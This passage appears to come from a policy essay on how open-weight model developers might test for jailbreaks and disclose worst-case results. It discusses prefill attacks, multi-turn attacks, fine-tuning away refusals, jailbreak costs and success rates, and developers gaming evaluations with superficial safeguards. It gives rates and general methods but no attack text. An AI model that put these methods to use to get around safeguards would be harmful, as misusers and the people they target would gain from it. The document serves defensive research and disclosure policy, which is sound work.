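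An adaptive search, in which the tester changes the attack in response to the model's answers, should come closer to the worst case. But its result depends on the tester's skill and budget. Skill made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests even when testers didn't adapt their attacks to the model. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those that experts had assembled from the same techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. If one developer hired experts and another relied on random search, the safer model could easily look worse.

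The random and expert attacks revealed largely the same weak areas. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93. This suggests that a low-effort fixed test can find the weak areas even if it underestimates how weak they are. However, the result comes from only two models, and adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI has left for later versions of the standard, might expose different weaknesses.

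FAR.AI accounts for effort by estimating the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, which is $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The host of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it becomes known, so the next attacker has to find another. But nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so one person pays for the search and everyone else can reuse the jailbreak for as long as the model is worth using.

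### Held-out conditions and outside testers

Private prefills would help guard against training to the test, and every public row in the grid could have a private counterpart with separate requests of similar difficulty. Where the public row uses a prefill, the private one would use a prefill of the same type and length in different words. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, already keeps a private set of prompts to prevent contamination. If a model complied with 3% of requests under the public prefill and 60% under the private one, its developer would need to explain the gap.

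An outside body would have to hold the private versions. It could publish each version when retiring it, so that others can check the earlier results.

The adaptive part of the test could have a fixed budget for every model. An outside tester might get, for example, three working days and 20,000 calls, with permission to combine any settings. The tester would then measure the most successful attack again on new requests to remove the effect of luck. The fixed budget would remove the largest source of unfairness, which is unequal effort, but the results still wouldn't be perfectly comparable because testers differ and learn from one model to the next.

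The tester should also try attacks that span several turns, since all six rows of the grid use single requests. Chang and colleagues found that multi-turn attacks were the main way open models failed.

Research on tampering gives a good reason not to leave this work to developers. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation by Casper and colleagues that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best resist only several hundred steps. People find it hard to attack their own work with much determination, so those who built the defences weren't necessarily dishonest. Developers who test their own models' refusals could well have the same difficulty.

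Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest that the platforms that host models could verify some claims. Running the public grid on the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face would cost about $19,000 in computing, or $38 per model. Checking the answers by hand at the same rate would take 15,000 hours, so a platform would have to rely mostly on automatic grading and save human checks for surprising results.

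Anyone can rerun the public rows once the weights are out, which should discourage developers from publishing false figures. But by then it is too late to change the release decision, so the private and adaptive tests have to take place before release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Their developers would therefore have to arrange outside testing themselves, as OpenAI did when it had SecureBio test the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

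## Should developers publish worst-case results at all?

Developers of open-weight models should publish the rates from their worst-case tests but leave the text of the attacks out of the model card. Builders and regulators can use the rates, which alone give little help to anyone planning misuse. This recommendation is a judgement, since nobody appears to have studied whether publishing these rates increases misuse.

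### Reasons to publish, and the replies

A builder who runs the weights herself also has to supply the filter, and how much the filter must block depends on what the weights do without it. If the weights comply with a share $R$ of harmful requests, and she wants the finished product to comply with at most $t$, the filter has to block this share of the harmful answers:

$$b \ge 1 - \frac{t}{R}$$

In the invented model card for the six-configuration test, the default rate of harmful answers is 2%. At that rate, a deployer who will accept 1% needs a filter that blocks half of them. If she drops the recommended system prompt, the rate is 9% and the filter has to block 89%. If her users can prefill answers, the rate is 81% and the filter has to block almost 99%.

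She could run the tests herself, but she would have to test every model on her shortlist, whereas each developer only has to test its own model once. Chae and colleagues consider a different objection, that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They answer that model cards are for technically capable readers, which is truer of a company than of a hobbyist. They also advise keeping the card short, which is sound advice for both, and a six-row table would follow it.

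The second argument for publishing is that nobody can recall a released model, so an open-weight developer has to find its weaknesses before release. People outside the company can judge the release decision only if they see what the developer's tests found. But nobody can recall a published attack either, as Struppek and colleagues warn about DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So the argument supports disclosing that a weakness exists, but not how to exploit it.

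Publishing worst-case results also makes it harder for developers to choose flattering settings. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of modified weights, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Developers have the same incentive when they choose configurations, because results can vary widely between them, as gpt-oss-120b's prefill results did. A developer could still run a weak attack and call the result its worst case, so the card also has to state which conditions the developer tried and how hard it searched.

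### Would the results help people who misuse models?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, and whether defenders can turn it into a fix that is widely adopted. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

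A line on a model card that reads "generic prefill, 81%" is of almost no use to someone trying to misuse the model, because prefilling is a documented feature and the line doesn't include the words that worked. The text of a prefill tailored to one model would help them more, since it may have taken hours to develop and anyone can paste it in seconds.

An attacker can use rates that are comparable across models to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models from least to most secure, and FAR.AI expects that attackers refused by one model will probably try several others. But the ranking saves them little time. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a simple search of about 15 minutes can find the building blocks of some of the jailbreaks that worked.

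Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a developer may as well publish an attack because someone else will sooner or later. They suggest asking which decision the whole field should make. Builders could compare models if every developer published its worst-case rates, but if all developers published their attack text, they would create a free library of attacks on models that nobody can fix.

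Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They were thinking of research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating a chief executive's voice, where the defence is to change how people trust one another. A compliance rate helps attackers much less than such research does, so their pessimism applies mainly to publishing the text of attacks.

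### Misread figures and the cost of candour

Some readers will mistake a worst-case figure for typical behaviour. Printing the default rate in the same table helps, though headlines may still leave it out. Omitting the worst case also misleads readers, as the 0.3% figure for direct requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro would have if reported alone.

A harder problem is that candid developers look worse than silent ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. Lawyers may also advise silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks could help people who sue the developer for negligence.

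This objection is weaker for open-weight models because anyone can test them after download. FAR.AI published its result for Kimi K3.1 Pro four days after the weights came out, so the developer of a popular model may gain only a few days by withholding its own results. A developer still benefits from withholding them if no outsider bothers to test the model. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could reward good documentation with verification badges or more prominent placement. It would probably help more if every developer filled in the same rows, since a high figure would then stand out less.

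The last objection is that a prefill result hardly matters because anyone can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model resists thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, an attack may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A configuration result applies to everyone who uses the original weights, including customers of hosts that accept prefills but don't allow retraining. It also shows whether a case for release that relies on refusals fails even without retraining.

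### Does capability matter more than refusals?

Because fine-tuning is cheap, determined misusers can remove a model's refusals, and what they can do afterwards depends on what the model knows. This supports the view that a model card should first report the model's capabilities with safeguards removed, and that the release decision should rest on them. Wallace and colleagues took this approach with fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

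For the most severe harms, this view is hard to dispute. Once someone has removed the safeguards, compliance is close to 1, so the product of compliance and accuracy in the safety gap metric is roughly the model's accuracy on hazardous subjects, and the original refusal rate no longer affects it.

A card written on this basis would begin with the model's capability in each severe-risk area after safeguards are removed. It would describe how the testers removed them, how much effort they spent, which other models they used for comparison, and the date of the comparison. Refusal rates would come later, as information for builders. Publishing the capability results should carry little risk. If capability is low, someone hoping to misuse the model learns only that it isn't much use, and if capability is dangerously high, the developer shouldn't release the weights.

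The approach works badly for harms that require no rare knowledge. Any competent model can write abuse or encourage self-harm, so a capability test would barely distinguish one model from another. A person in distress is also very unlikely to retrain a model before talking to it. Refusals therefore provide much of the protection against these harms, and builders need to know whether the model still refuses under a new system prompt.

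The comparison with other models can also mislead. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a moving target, using its own framework and without external oversight. (Outside reviewers did advise on the tests, but OpenAI made the decision.) Suppose each new release may exceed the best existing open model by 5%. After ten releases in a row, capability has risen by

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

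although every step looked marginal. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field is useful here too, since a rule that seems harmless for one developer can add up when all of them follow it. A card should therefore also compare the model with something that doesn't move, such as the score of human experts.

### What carries over from software security

Software security has a long-established compromise between secrecy and publication, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which gets a limited time, traditionally a few months, to write a fix before the researcher publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such arrangements since 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, this means no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

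Disclosing software vulnerabilities works because companies can patch them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that companies can often write a patch within weeks, that it fully removes the flaw, and that it often reaches users automatically. An open-weight developer can train a new version that resists the attack, but can't install it on anyone else's machine. Compressed and fine-tuned copies of the old version may also keep the weakness.

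Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how patches spread, describes computers that hold several copies of the same code. The owner updates one copy, believes the computer is fixed, and remains vulnerable through another. That owner wants the fix because she is at risk, whereas a person who misuses an open-weight model benefits from the weakness and so has reason to keep the old copy.

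Locks may be a closer comparison. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A building's owners could still pay for new locks, but no one can replace the copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded.

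A private warning still gives hosts time to block prefills or add filters, builders time to restrict what their users write, and the developer time to fix the next version. The length of the embargo should depend on how long these steps take, probably weeks rather than months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. For weights that people have already downloaded, only the set period makes sense, because the developer can't fix those copies.

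FAR.AI's policy, as Struppek and colleagues describe it, is to report patchable flaws to developers and share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. A weakness in open weights fits both categories, because the developer can fix its own service and its next model but not the copies already downloaded. It seems best to warn the developer and the main hosts first, then publish the rate and the general type of attack.

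Finding everyone to warn is difficult when dozens of companies may host the same model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Hosts of that model could subscribe to the same tag.

Existing reporting channels fall short of this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations, but the four forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about their own company's systems. Most of the 12 ask only for the model's name or leave further details to free text, although developers said they also need the version and how the person accessed the model. A report about an open-weight model should also state the configuration, because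 the recipient may not be able to reproduce the flaw without it. The researchers' own tool lets a person send one standard report to several recipients.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even the ones it has fixed, unless it consents. If an open-weight developer used the same terms, builders might never learn of a permanent weakness in the model they run. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, which publishes jailbreak results, so he has an interest in looser agreements.)

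### Choosing a form of disclosure

| Form | What outsiders get | Who gains most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Attack text, code and results | Researchers who want to repeat the test or build a defence | Unskilled misusers can copy it for as long as the weights circulate |
| Aggregate rate without attack text | Rates by configuration, type of attack and effort | Builders and buyers | Readers have to trust the tester |
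| Results for an authority or trusted tester only | Nothing, or a brief verdict | Officials who can question the developer before release | Builders can't use the results |
| Delayed results | The rates, some weeks later | Hosts that need time to respond | Builders choose models without the rates in the meantime |
| Delayed weights | A hosted version first | Testers, while the developer can still change its plans | Little gain if nobody tests the model or acts on the findings |

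Developers can publish some material and restrict the rest. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, publishes its test protocol, cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules, but provides the full transcripts only to peer reviewers and the companies affected. The researchers also offer reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. Changing the files would change the code, so an auditor can confirm later that nobody has altered them. The code can't show that the tests were good or that the researchers included every result, but it makes the record much harder to rewrite after a dispute.

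FAR.AI does something similar with its leaderboard, publishing the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak and some excerpts but withholding certain attacks. The equivalent for a model card would be a public table of rates, with the attack text available to an outside tester who can confirm the rates.

Giving results only to an authority keeps the attack text private, but builders don't see the results, and the approach depends on which models the authority reviews. MacCarthy calls the US government's voluntary review "secretive" and says little is known about it. It apparently excludes open-weight models, so their developers couldn't rely on it. Authorities can publish what they find, as NIST did with the joint American and British findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability while the weights were still unavailable for download.

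That was possible because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The 11-day gap was a small example of staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release so that developers can observe unexpected uses and adjust safeguards before the final step, though they found no report of it for any of the ten popular language models they surveyed. Eleven days is enough time to run the six-configuration test, but probably not to retrain a model that fails it.

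Delay also stops helping once somebody else releases something equivalent. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding the weights back was futile.

### Evidence on what publication does

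No public study seems to compare misuse of open-weight models before and after someone published a worst-case result. Even for ordinary software, the older paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that data on attacks caused by disclosure were rare. The main exception it cites found that the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, about half of the first year's exploits happen in the first three months. If misuse of models followed a similar curve, which nobody has shown, an embargo would merely postpone the period of heaviest misuse, so it would help only if hosts used the time to prepare.

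Slightly more evidence exists about developers' conduct, but it is anecdotal and mixed. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its tests of GPT-5 and the disclosure of its benchmark on harmful persuasion led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. However, FAR.AI is describing its own influence, and the models were closed. Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the change to outside pressure, but that pressure came from a government rather than a published test score.

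Other cases suggest that publicity can achieve very little. A jailbreak already public for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on V4-Pro. OpenAI's fine-tuning study didn't prompt DeepSeek or Alibaba to present anything comparable in the following weeks. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no good data showing that embarrassment makes software companies improve, but it did find some anecdotes of companies that ignored it. Private reports can fail too. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests to xAI's safety address and received only an automated reply.

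Researchers could collect better evidence. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how the likelihood of attacks on software changes with disclosure and patching. A host that accepts prefills could similarly count attempts to prefill harmful answers before and after a result is published, both for the model named and for comparable models. Chae and colleagues suggest long-term comparisons of misuse between models with more and less complete documentation, but warn that causation would be hard to establish. Counts from hosts would also miss people who run the weights privately, whom no later fix can reach.
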